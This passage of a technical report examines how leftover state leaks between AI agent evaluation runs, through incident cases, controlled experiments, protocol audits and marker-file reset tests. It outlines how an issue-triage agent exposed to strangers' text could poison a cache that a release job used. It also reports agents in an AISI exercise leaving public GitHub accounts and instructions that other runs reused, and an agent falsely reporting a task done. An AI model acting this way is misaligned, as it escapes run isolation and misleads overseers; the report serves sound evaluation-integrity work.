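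The measurements come from this one user. A reply on Cursor's behalf called the missing clean-up "a real bug on our side" and confirmed that the folder counts and dates matched the way the product creates its caches. The thread does not show how many other users had the same problem.

The account shows that state persisted, but not that a later session used it. Each session had its own cache folder, according to the reply, so a new build would not normally use an older session's cache. An agent that searched the disk for earlier work, as the one in the benchmark did, could still have found it. The more obvious danger is a full disk, which can make one session after another fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability. Anthropic warns that shared state can cause such correlated failures as well as inflated scores.

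Cursor replied with several workarounds, which differ in how well they isolate sessions. Deleting folders older than a week saves space but leaves up to a week of earlier sessions on the disk. Moving the cache to a named volume makes its size easier to see, but the cache then survives rebuilds as well. A tmpfs mount separates sessions if the operator stops the container between them.

Cloud services can also reuse containers without the operator choosing to. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether long instructions written for a particular profession help an agent. The tests included 60 bioinformatics problems. Each run started with an empty working directory and a new agent process, but not necessarily in a new container. A reused container still had the packages that earlier runs had installed and the files they had left in `/tmp` and `/root`.

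Kassis found no sign that any run had read another's results, but the harness had not logged container identifiers, so there is no way to tell which runs shared a container. Kassis also repeated the main comparison without the first of the three runs per problem, to check for anomalies in that run. The agent's disadvantage with the long instructions fell only from 10.0 to 9.2 percentage points. This comparison can't rule out an effect of leftover state, because the second and third runs had the most opportunity to inherit it.

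Leftover files can also hide a missing step until someone tries the same work in a new container. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which agents create software engineering benchmarks. The system checks each stage by rerunning the agent's scripts in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 benchmark instances, a stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in the fresh one. The most common reason was that a build relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

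The figure shows how unreliable a successful result in a used container can be. If the operators had kept working in the agents' containers, those builds would have kept succeeding and the missing steps would have stayed hidden. The figure does not measure how often one run uses another's leftovers, because these agents depended on their own.

### A cache shared with a release job

A cache can connect two jobs that run on different machines, as the section on build caches explained. This happened at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, although the public evidence does not prove that altered content passed through the cache. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account. In December 2025, Cline added an automated job in which Claude read and sorted the issues (bug reports and requests) opned on its public GitHub page. The job ran on a temporary machine and had no permission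 to push code.

The job that ran the agent shared a cache with the nightly job that prepared Cline's releases, which had access to the publishing credentials. GitHub gives every job in a repository access to the repository's caches, even jobs that nobody has set up to use them. Anyone could open an issue and the agent could run commands, so a stranger's text could affect what the release job later restored from the cache.

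On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant mentioned earlier, on users' computers without their consent. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found that the only other change to its contents was the version number.

An attacker could certainly have used the cache to obtain the credentials, and someone probably did. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the cache and credits the security researcher Adnan Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs. The post-mortem does not confirm that a release job restored altered files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly" used the cache to obtain the credentials, and one report it lists calls this "suspected" in its title.

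Khan, who did not work for Cline, found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January, but Cline did not act until Khan published the findings on 9 February. The company then removed the affected jobs within half an hour. It also stopped using GitHub's caches in every job that handles publishing credentials, so the release job no longer depends on anyone keeping the cache clean.

Cline's first attempt to replace its credentials failed for a related reason. Staff deleted the wrong token and then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked eight days later, when someone used it to publish the package. Cline now checks each revocation by testing the credential itself.

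### Accounts on a public service

Some leftover state survives any reset the operator can perform. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, and AISI had deliberately given it access to the open internet. One agent left accounts and other material on GitHub, with public instructions for reusing them. Agents in other runs found the material and used it.

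The agents did not break out of their virtual machines. The accounts were on GitHub's servers, so reverting the machines would not have removed them. Another difference from the benchmark case is that the first agent left instructions for others working on the same challenge, whereas the earlier benchmark runs had only saved their results.

AISI describes the agents both as "subsequent" and as being assessed at the same time, so some of the runs probably overlapped. Resetting the environment after one run could not isolate it from another that had already started. The operator would have to restrict what each agent can write to or read from the outside service during its run.

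A security monitor raised the first alarm on 28 July after detecting unusual outgoing traffic from one of the testing systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed the full set with automated scans and expert reading. The reuse of accounts did not trigger the alarm. An agent signing in to an existing account may look unremarkable in a single run's record, and a reviewer has to compare several records to see that another run created the account.

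AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. It is also adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring of evaluations, and its staff must now actively justify giving an agent internet access. The exercise was meant to compare an existing simulated network with a new one, but runs that shared accounts can't count as separate measurements.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Path | Did an agent look for the state? | What drew attention to it | Did another run use it? |
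|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | neighbouring workspaces | yes | run log | yes |
| Anthropic | Git history | yes | not reported | yes |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, GAIA | operator's home directory | no, inherited | not reported | not reported |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues, OSWorld | address in the harness's memory | no, inherited | not reported | yes |
| Cursor user | writable layer | no, inherited | user with a full disk | not reported |
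| Kassis | reused cloud containers | no, inherited | researcher's own check | no sign of it |
| Rizwan | build cache on a server | no, inherited | outside researcher | suspected |
| AISI | accounts on a public service | found it, search not described | traffic monitor, then review | yes |

In most cases of confirmed use, an agent opened or used earlier material through its own actions. This does not mean that inherited state is less common or less harmful. Reviewers can recognise a search or copy command in a log, but the log may show nothing unusual when a program reads an old file automatically. The OSWorld agents, for instance, were following their instructions on what appeared to be the right machine.

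These cases also show that reading logs is not enough to find leftover state. The Cursor user noticed a full disk, and Khan found Cline's shared cache by examining how its jobs were set up. Neither discovery depended on an agent behaving suspiciously. Running the same work in a fresh container, as *BenchMeUp* does, can reveal a hidden dependency even when nobody knows which file caused it.

None of the reports describes finding the problem through a routine test of the reset, such as a marker file. A marker file in a neighbouring workspace or the home directory could have revealed those paths before any agent used them. It would not have caught the outdated OSWorld address, because catching that requires checking that each agent is connected to its assigned machine.

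## Controlled experiments on leftover state

Case reports rarely show how an agent would have done without the leftover state, because usually nobody ran the same task from a clean start for comparison. Experiments can make that comparison, but they have to establish separately whether a given reset lets one run affect the next and how much an agent's work changes when it starts with state left by another run.

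Researchers can test the two questions separately. A program can test a reset by repeating the same fixed actions under different resets, so no language model is needed. Researchers can study an agent's reaction without a faulty reset by putting the old state in place themselves. None of the experiments below combines the two tests.

### The same actions under different resets

Casheekar and Tangirala tested resets directly with a program that replays a fixed list of tool calls against a small web service on the same computer. The service keeps its data between runs. It acknowledges each write request at once but applies the write 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later.

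The runs come in pairs. Run A requests a write and ends. Run B starts with fresh task files and its own starting value in the service, and it succeeds if that value is still there when the program scores the run. Each condition has 200 pairs, 50 for each delay.

| Condition | What the program does | Pairs in which A changed B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | A and B use the same stored value | 150 of 200 |
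| Separate namespaces | A and B store their values under different keys | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset | waits for A's write to finish, then restores and checks B's starting value | 0 of 200 |
| No write | A requests nothing | 0 of 200 |
| Reversed order | B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

All 150 pairs with a delay above zero were affected. The 50 zero-delay pairs were clean, even though A and B shared the same storage. In the clean pairs, A's write finished within about a third of a millisecond, and B then overwrote it by setting its own starting value. B's set-up therefore worked as a reset whenever it came after the write.

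The last two rows of the table rule out a fault in B itself, since B fails only when A has run first and requested a write. The counts don't measure how often this happens in real evaluations, because the researchers chose the delays. If three of the four delays had been zero, the same mechanism would have produced 50 affected pairs instead of 150.

### A write that arrives after the reset

A service can apply a change after the reset and overwrite the restored value. In the invented timeline below, the value should be "start" when run B begins, but run A's write, delayed by 100 milliseconds, changes it to "A".

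| Time | Reset as soon as run A ends | Reset after the write finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Run A requests the write and ends | Run A requests the write and ends |
| 10 ms | The operator restores "start" and checks it | The operator waits |
| 20 ms | Run B begins | The operator waits |
| 100 ms | The service changes the value to "A" | The service changes the value to "A" |
| 110 ms | Run B reads "A" | The operator restores "start" and checks it |
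| 120 ms | Run B continues with the wrong value | Run B begins and reads "start" |

In the middle column, the operator's check at 10 milliseconds passes. A marker-file test at that moment would also pass, because the pending write has not yet reached storage. Reverting a virtual machine to a snapshot helps only if the program holding the pending write is inside that machine.

If a reset waits for pending writes to finish, it takes at least as long as the slowest one. Cancelling the writes can be faster, but the operator needs confirmation that they can no longer happen, not just that the cancellation request was received. Separate namespaces avoid the wait because the earlier run's write still arrives, but under a key that the next run never reads. Namespaces protect only the data they separate, so the earlier run can still affect the next through a shared account or credential.

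A delayed write can also make run A's own score wrong. Casheekar and Tangirala recorded 50 successes in 200 trials when they scored the write at the end of the run, and 200 when they waited for the write to finish. An evaluator who adds a short pause before scoring gets the right score for A, but the pause doesn't protect the next run, because A's value stays in the shared storage until someone restores it.

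An evaluator needs a list of unfinished operations to know what to wait for. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record", with an entry for each operation or resource that could still change something after the run ends. Each entry includes a job number or similar handle that the evaluator can use to check the current status with the service. It also notes how another run could encounter the result. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, because the software that fills it may have missed an operation.

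### Starting from work that another agent called finished

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured how well agents continue from another agent's failed work. They drew tasks from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench and from DeepSWE, which consists of long programming tasks in code repositories. They prepared the starting states in four steps:

1. Agents based on three models from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM attempted the tasks from a clean start, with up to eight hours for each attempt.
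2. The researchers kept attempts that the agent had submitted as complete but that failed the benchmark's hidden tests.
3. Two reviewers checked that each attempt was a coherent effort to do the task and that the tests matched the request.
4. The researchers rebuilt each final state and confirmed that it still failed.

This produced 198 states from 111 tasks. Most look nearly finished. The median DeepSWE state has nine changed files and already passes 98.4% of the hidden tests. The Terminal-Bench states can also contain installed software and running processes.

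Five other agents then worked from these states. Each received the original request and was not told that anyone had worked on the task before or that the attempt had failed. They also attempted the same tasks from a clean start, with the same instructions, tests and budget. The table gives success rates in percent, and the researchers calculated the drops before rounding.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Drop | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Drop |
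|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 71.4 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

Every agent did worse when starting from the inherited states, and this held for the states left by each of the three earlier models. The ranking on DeepSWE also changed. Gemini fell from first to third and GLM from second to fourth, while Qwen rose from last to second. Scores could therefore favour the wrong agent if an evaluator's environment leaked this kind of work between runs. The Terminal-Bench ranking changed less, but it is based on only 21 tasks, so a single task is worth almost five percentage points.

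Li and colleagues also looked only at tasks that an agent had solved from a clean start. On DeepSWE, the three agents in this analysis failed 63.4% to 79.0% of the time when they attempted those tasks from the inherited states. These rates probably overstate the effect, because some of the attempts would also have failed in a second clean run. The drops in the table don't have this problem, because they include every task, solved or not.

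### Why the errors stay in place

In *SWE-Residual*, agents inspected the inherited changes in every DeepSWE run. They could have used Git to discard those changes and start again, but none did. In failed runs, they kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines the earlier agent had written.

In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of those tests from a clean start, so the tests were not too hard for them. Li and colleagues call the pattern "acceptance bias", meaning that the agent decides what remains to be done based on the inherited work, without checking that work against the request.

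The effect is clearest in files that the official solution changes but the earlier agent had not. Agents changed at least one such file in 40.5% to 47.9% of clean runs, compared with 6.7% to 15.0% of runs from inherited states. In the inherited runs, agents often opened these files without changing them.

In one example, Gemini-3.8-Flash had to add encryption to a backup program. It looked through the inherited changes and ran the package's own tests, which passed. It submitted after 43 steps without editing a file, and its final message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Eleven hidden tests failed, although the same model had passed all eleven from a clean start.

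Keeping somebody else's changes is often sensible, because uncommitted edits in a real repository may belong to the user, who would be annoyed if an agent deleted them. But an agent can keep the edits and still compare them with the request, and there is little sign that agents did this in most of the failed runs.

Agents can notice a defect in earlier work and still fail. GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures, far more often than three of the other agents did, but its DeepSWE score still fell by 32.0 points.

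In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing mistakes and repairing them in desktop tasks. They had six agents resume from 2,250 states that contained an earlier mistake, such as an order with the wrong quantity. In the main test, each agent resumed its own failed attempts, with the recorded history but no warning. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the mistakes at any of the tested points. On average, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the mistake and 12.2% when it didn't. Many agents identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. An agent that finds leftover state usually has even less information, because it doesn't have the history of the run that made the mistake.

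### Correct and incorrect leftovers

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that inherit a correct solution leave it alone. It uses FixedBench, a set of 200 real bug reports for which the researchers had already applied the official fix. Agents still made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

This looks like the opposite of acceptance bias, but the researchers also gave two of the agents 150 cases with an incorrect fix from a small model, so the agents should have changed the code. The table shows how often each agent made no meaningful change. With the "check first" instructions, the agent had to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or report that it was gone.

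| Agent and instructions | Correct fix: left alone | Incorrect fix: left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, check first | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, check first | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Both agents left incorrect fixes alone at least as often as correct ones. The two columns use different sets of cases, so small differences between them mean little, but an agent that could tell good fixes from bad ones should leave the correct ones alone far more often. The instructions made the agents less willing to edit both correct and incorrect fixes, and did not help them tell which were which.

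Incorrect fixes also reduced success, as in *SWE-Residual*. Given only the bug report, Sonnet solved 8.7% of cases when it started from an incorrect fix and 27.3% of the same cases when it started from unmodified code. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% and 24.4%, respectively.

### Does the old conversation help or harm?

Leftover state can include a record of the earlier agent's actions, such as session history kept on a settings volume. *Recovery-Bench*, a benchmark that predates *SWE-Residual*, tests agents on such records together with the leftover files. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a version in which GPT-4o mini attempted Terminal-Bench tasks and five stronger models continued from its failed attempts.

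The stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% on the recovery tasks. Part of this difference may come from the choice of tasks, because the recovery set contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which are probably harder than average. *SWE-Residual* avoids this problem by using the same tasks in both conditions. The ranking also changed in this experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4 falling from first place to third and GPT-5 moving to first.

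The changed files alone reduced success on Recovery-Bench. Adding a summary of the earlier actions reduced it further, and success was lowest with the full record of those actions. Deleting old conversations but keeping the files would therefore have removed only part of the harm.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that a record of an earlier agent's work can also help. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had three models continue. The models always received the partly edited repository, and in some runs they also received the full record or notes. With the full record, they solved 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points more tasks than with the repository alone. They also needed 57% to 59% fewer actions and tool results, because they spent less effort working out what the earlier agent had tried.

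The two results may differ because of who wrote the record. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Handoff Tax* by switching between a stronger and a cheaper model partway through 500 programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points. The comparisons leave out tasks that the starting model finished before the switch.

| Earlier model | Model that continues | Clean start | Inherited files | Files and full record |
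|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 79.7 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6 | 75.4 | 81.0 |

Opus and Sol did worse when they inherited a weaker model's files, and worse still with its record. Haiku and Luna benefited from both. This fits Recovery-Bench, where strong models continued a weak model's failures. Whether earlier work helps or hurts therefore seems to depend on how it compares with what the next agent would produce alone.

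The researchers also used existing clean runs to calculate what a clean restart would have cost with the stronger models. When Opus continued from Haiku's files, the average cost per task was $0.81, including Haiku's work. Discarding the files and starting over with Opus would have cost $0.90 and raised the solve rate by almost seven percentage points. With the GPT models, starting over would have cost one cent more and raised the solve rate by four points.

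### When leftover state helps

In the bottom two rows of that table, an agent does better because of what an earlier agent left on the disk. If this happened by accident in an evaluation, Luna would appear almost 12 percentage points more capable than it is. The copied results in *ResearchGym*, described in the previous section, would have given an agent a similar advantage if the researchers had counted that run.

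Correct solutions can pass to the next agent largely intact. KC and Budathoki found that the earlier agent had already solved the task at 61 of their interruption points. The next agent, given only the repository, ended with a correct solution in 77.0% to 95.1% of those cases, compared with 13.6% to 23.6% at the 110 points where the task was unfinished. An evaluation that leaked both kinds of state would mostly reflect how well the earlier agent had done.

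Even failed work may occasionally help a later attempt. Qwen-3.8-Flash failed 44 of the 90 DeepSWE tasks in *SWE-Residual* from a clean start, and the published rates imply that it succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts at those tasks from inherited states. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second clean attempt could also have succeeded. But inheriting a nearly complete solution might well let an agent finish a task it could not have solved alone.

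Leftover evidence can also improve an agent's judgement. In FixedBench, agents looked at the Git history in 63.8% of the cases where they correctly left the code alone and 31.4% of those where they made unnecessary edits. When the repository already contained a test for the fixed bug, the share of correct decisions rose from 65.0% to 72.7% for Sonnet and from 60.5% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. This is a reason to keep history and tests between sessions in ordinary development, but in an evaluation the history can reveal an earlier run's solution.

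### What the experiments leave unmeasured

No experiment has measured the effect of each persistence path separately. *SWE-Residual* and the handoff studies put the old work directly into the repository or machine where the agent starts, so it is easy to find. State in a neighbouring folder might go unread, while an old package in a shared cache might take effect without the agent looking at it. The drops of 20.6 to 53.5 points therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a leftover cache, browser profile or credential.

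The states in *SWE-Residual* also differ from what a faulty reset would leave. The paper uses only failed attempts, whereas a faulty reset would preserve successful work as well. It excludes attempts that changed only caches, logs or build output. When an attempt changed other files too, the DeepSWE states kept the caches, logs and build output, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the edited code.

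All the experiments with coding agents used earlier work on the same task. Many of the paths in this report connect different tasks, for example when several projects share a package cache or a login. The experiments provide no evidence on whether old files from another project would only waste an agent's time or would supply a wrong setting that nobody checks.

It is also largely unknown how effects accumulate over many sessions. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares agents that keep their experience between tasks with agents that lose it. The environment persists in both conditions, so the comparison can't show what resetting it would change. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), agents learned reusable skills from five episodes, and changing only their order changed which learning method ranked first. Those skills were deliberate memory, but leftover files could plausibly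 make results depend on task order too.

Related work examines interruptions within a single task. *ContinuityBench* stops an agent partway through and resumes it from the live environment with different amounts of context. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) uses tasks in which a reset erases records the agent still needs, such as a table of items it has inspected. That design measures the harm from resetting too much, which an operator has to weigh against the harm from resetting too little.

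To test the paths directly, researchers would run the same agent on the same tasks in a clean environment and in environments with leftover state added through one path at a time. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, detecting a change of 20 percentage points takes about 100 runs per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a five-point change takes about 1,570. Testing seven kinds of path against a clean environment would then take about 12,600 runs to detect a five-point change, or fewer if the researchers compared results task by task. Ganz and colleagues used 58,000 runs for their programming study.

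## Audits of published protocols and tests of running sandboxes

An evaluator can check whether runs were separate by reading a benchmark's description of how it resets its environment, or by testing the reset on a running system. Evaluators can read the description of a system they don't operate, but they learn only what someone wrote down. Testing shows what the reset did in the places the tester examined.

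### Ten published protocols

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the papers and official documentation of ten agent evaluations, using sources available on 15 August 2026. They checked what the evaluators reset or deliberately keep, what happens to unfinished work when a run ends, and what justifies counting the runs as separate trials. They rated a point "explicit" if a public source gave the rule and the resources it covers, and "partial" if the rule's scope or evidence was incomplete.

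| Protocol | Reset or retention | Unfinished work | Evidence that runs were separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | explicit | not reported | partial |
| WorkArena | explicit | not reported | partial |
| OSWorld | explicit | not reported | partial |
| SWE-bench | explicit | partial | explicit |
| τ-bench | explicit | not applicable | explicit |
| ToolSandbox | explicit | not applicable | partial |
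| TheAgentCompany | partial | not reported | partial |
| RE-Bench | partial | not reported | partial |
| Cybench | explicit | not reported | partial |
| AgentCanary | explicit | partial | explicit |

Eight protocols explicitly specify reset or retention and two do so partially, but only three include explicit evidence that runs were separate. OSWorld, for example, reverts its virtual machine to a snapshot before each task, but its documentation does not cover services outside the machine.

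Six protocols don't report what happens to unfinished work. In RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research tasks, an agent can start long computations in the background, but the sources don't state what happens to them when time runs out. The question does not arise in τ-bench and ToolSandbox because their simulated tools finish each change before returning a result.

These counts cover only ten protocols, which Casheekar and Tangirala chose to include different ways in which effects can outlast a run, so they can't be used to estimate how common the gaps are. One person assigned all the ratings and nobody repeated the work, so another rater might have judged borderline cases differently. For example, SWE-bench and Cybench both run tasks in Docker containers, but only SWE-bench received "explicit" in the last column, partly because its documentation states that the containers isolate each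 task.

The review also covers only public documents. An evaluator may have unpublished safeguards, so "not reported" is not evidence of a leak. Similarly, "explicit" does not show that the reset works.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The "explicit" reset ratings for τ-bench and Cybench rest entirely on an earlier audit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for people who design or use benchmarks and applies it to ten popular ones. One item on the form published by the UIUC Kang Lab is "Residual data or state are fully cleared between runs". A benchmark gets one point if it satisfies an item and none if it doesn't.

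Nine of the ten benchmarks passed this item. The exception was BIRD, in which a model writes database queries. BIRD neither opens the database file read-only nor restores it between runs, so a query that changes data could affect later runs. Either measure would prevent this.

The nine passes are weaker evidence than they look, because the reviewers mostly named the mechanism for clearing state. They passed four benchmarks on the grounds that these use Docker containers and clear the state between runs. The published assessments don't describe any test in which someone left a file and checked whether it survived the reset.

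Razzhigaev and colleagues later reported failures on two of the benchmarks that passed, both caused by their own harness. GAIA passed because the benchmark does not modify the environment, but their early GAIA runs could leave files on the operator's desktop. OSWorld passed because it uses virtual machines, but their agents acted on the wrong machines after resets. GAIA does not come with an open-source harness, so how well runs are isolated depends on each team's own software, which an audit of the benchmark does not cover.

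KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors. In the main text of their audit, Zhu and colleagues cite it as a failure to clear old state, because correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In the detailed assessment, however, they pass it on clearing state between runs and fault it for not isolating the agent from the answers. The detailed assessment fits the defect better, because the reference program and the agent's program run one after the other in the same process, within a single evaluation.

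Zhu and colleagues measured how much several other defects distort scores. They found, for instance, that an agent that does nothing succeeds 38% of the time on τ-bench's airline tasks. They did not measure the effect of leftover state, so it is unknown whether BIRD's unprotected database has ever changed a result.

### Specifying the reset and recording what remains open

Evaluation software can make the reset easier to audit by giving it a defined place in the code. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing agents. Reset is part of its environment contract, the set of operations that the rest of the software can call on any sandbox. A sandbox developer can implement the reset by restoring a file-system snapshot, clearing temporary folders, restarting services or recreating the task's state.

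These four methods differ in what they reset. Clearing temporary folders does not clear the home directory, and restarting a service normally keeps its stored data. Two sandboxes can therefore both offer a reset operation but let different state survive, so an auditor has to read the implementation as well as the contract.

A sandbox may have no reset code to read. In the published code, the basic reset operation is empty, and a developer can leave it that way. The short sample sandbox has no reset of its own, so if someone completed it without adding one, the software could call reset, receive no error and clear nothing.

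AlphaDiana is stricter about how runs share sandboxes. It resets pooled sandboxes before reuse, and in its strict mode it stops the whole run if it can't set up the sandboxes properly. Attempts that update a shared memory run one at a time, without automatic retries, because a failed attempt may already have changed the memory a retry would read. AlphaDiana has separate controls for file resets and memory retention. When Zhou and colleagues let agents based on Qwen3.5-27B keep memory between attempts at mathematics problems, accuracy rose in the OpenCode harness and fell in OpenClaw and ZeroClaw.

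A reset specification doesn't show what a particular run left unfinished. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record to fill this gap. The invented entry below uses their nine fields. In run A, an agent asks a shared test shop to change a price, and the shop queues the request.

| Field | When run A ends | After a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Run and task | run A, task 12 | unchanged |
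| Initiating event | step 31, request to change a price | unchanged |
| Resource and controller | the price, controlled by the shop's queue | unchanged |
| Handle for checking | job 5501 | unchanged |
| Status | pending | completed |
| Possible later change | success or failure | none from this job |
| Route to other runs | any run that uses the shop | unchanged |
| Verification | none, only an acknowledgement | the shop reports the job as finished |
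| Treatment in the analysis | unresolved | A's result is final, A and B count as one unit |

Run A's result is final once the job completes, but the new price is still visible in run B. The evaluator can count A and B as one unit, as in the last row, or restore the price before B starts and count them separately. Grouping the runs changes only the statistics, so the new price stays in the shop.

Programs that wrap the agent's tools can fill in most of these fields automatically, and process monitors and transaction logs can fill in others. Agents can also report further effects, but Casheekar and Tangirala recommend checking those reports against the system where possible.

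### A marker-file test, step by step

A marker-file test checks the reset directly. It works best if a script writes the markers, because an agent might skip a location or misreport what it did. The script should run under the agent's user account and with the same permissions, so it can write wherever the agent can.

1. List the places a session can write. The operator starts with the configured mounts and volumes, then looks from inside the sandbox for other writable folders, such as a home directory that the container software mounts by default.
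2. Write a different random string to a file in each place, and note which string went where. New strings for every test prevent confusion with markers from an earlier one.
3. Search for all the strings before the reset. If the search can't find a marker now, its absence later will mean nothing.
4. End the session and run the usual reset, with the same commands and timing as in normal operation.
5. Start the next session in the usual way and search the contents of every file it can read. A search by file name alone would miss a copy under another name.
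6. Search again some minutes later, in case a synchronising client or a delayed write brings something back.

If a marker turns up somewhere the script did not write it, some program has copied it. The test should also include a place meant to survive, such as the repository. If the marker there is missing after the reset, either the search is faulty or the reset deletes too much.

In the development container from the first section, an operator who expected only the repository to survive a rebuild would also find markers in the settings volume and the package cache.

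Some state needs a different kind of marker, because a text search of the disk would not find it.

| Place | Marker | Check in the next session |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service | a record with a unique name | ask the service for that record |
| Browser storage | a cookie with an expiry date and a local-storage entry on a test site | open the site and read both |
| Credential helper | a made-up password for a made-up server | request the password for that server |
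| Package cache | a harmless test package with a unique version number | install it with the network switched off |
| Process memory | a background process with a unique name | list the running processes |

A made-up password stored in one session can be used to test whether the credential helper keeps it after a reset. No server accepts the password, so nobody has to revoke it afterwards. A test package in the package manager's cache is more informative than a loose file there, because it can show that the package manager would use what an earlier session left.

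### LatticeFlow's session test

LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a version of this test with two checks, for agents that run on Anthropic's managed service. To test memory, the tester tells the agent a secret in one session and asks about it in the next, and a second model judges whether the reply shows any knowledge of the secret. To test files, the agent writes a unique string to a known path, and the tester confirms from the tool's output that the write succeeded. In the next session, the tester asks the agent to retrieve the file and searches the results of all its tool calls for the string.

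Confirming the write and reading the tool results directly are both good design, because neither depends on the agent's account. The two checks should also be separate, because in one of LatticeFlow's sample results the agent has no memory of the first session, but a read command still returns the file.

The file check covers only one location, under `/tmp` in the samples. The rebuilt development container above would pass it even though three persistence paths were open. An agent that never tried to read the file would also pass, because the score depends on whether any tool call returned the string.

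LatticeFlow points out that the platform guarantees isolation in Anthropic's cloud environments. Customers who host the sandboxes themselves have only a configuration written to match what they intended, so they have more reason to run such a test. They are also more likely to have added their own mounts and caches, which a check of one path would miss.

### How many clean resets are enough

A single test is enough to find a leak that occurs at every reset, such as a named volume that the reset never deletes. Repeated tests help find intermittent leaks, such as those that occur when a clean-up command times out or a delayed write arrives after the reset.

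Suppose a reset leaks with probability p, meaning that the next session finds at least one marker. If the resets are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a reset leaks 5% of the time, the chance of 59 clean results in a row is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, and a higher leak rate makes that chance smaller. After 59 clean resets, the operator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 5%. With 58 resets the chance is 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 needed for that conclusion.

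| Leak rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean resets needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A limit of 5% may be too loose for a large evaluation. Over 1,000 runs, a leak rate just under 5% would mean almost 50 leaks. If each reset takes a minute, a script can test 299 of them in about five hours without running a language model.

If one of the 59 resets leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 7.8%. The operator will usually look for the cause instead of accepting that rate. After a repair, the count restarts from zero because the earlier results came from a different reset procedure.

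The resets also have to be independent and typical. Fifty-nine resets of an idle machine in one afternoon provide little evidence about a busy machine on which thirty sandboxes close at once. Varying the load, host and session length makes the test more representative, but the calculation can't show whether the operator has varied them enough.

The result applies only to places where the operator wrote a marker. Suppose a sandbox has seven writable places outside the image, and the operator marks six. If the reset clears those six every time but never clears the seventh, all 59 tests are clean, yet every session still inherits whatever the previous one left in the seventh place. More repetitions would not reveal this, because they would check only the same six places.

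### Comparing file listings

A file listing can reveal places that the operator forgot to mark. Before the first session, a script records the path, permissions and content hash of every file in the new sandbox and in every mounted host folder. The script runs again after a session and a reset, and the operator compares the two records. A shell history file or a new entry in a browser profile would show up as a difference.

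The hashes matter because a program can change a file without changing its size. Some differences will be harmless, such as new log entries. The operator can identify most of these by resetting twice with no session in between and noting which files change.

Listings don't cover remote services or process memory. Comparing them shows only how the sandbox differs from its recorded starting state, so it misses an earlier session's files if they were already in the snapshot and therefore appear in both listings. A listing also misses any folder that the script couldn't read, so the script should report such folders instead of skipping them.

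### Reversing the order of runs

An order test compares task results instead of searching files. The evaluator runs task A and then task B, repeats them in the opposite order, and runs each alone in a new environment. Suppose both tasks require the agent to create a user called "test1" in the same web application. Each succeeds alone, but whichever runs second fails because the name is taken. The order test reveals this problem even if the evaluator can't search the files on the application's server.

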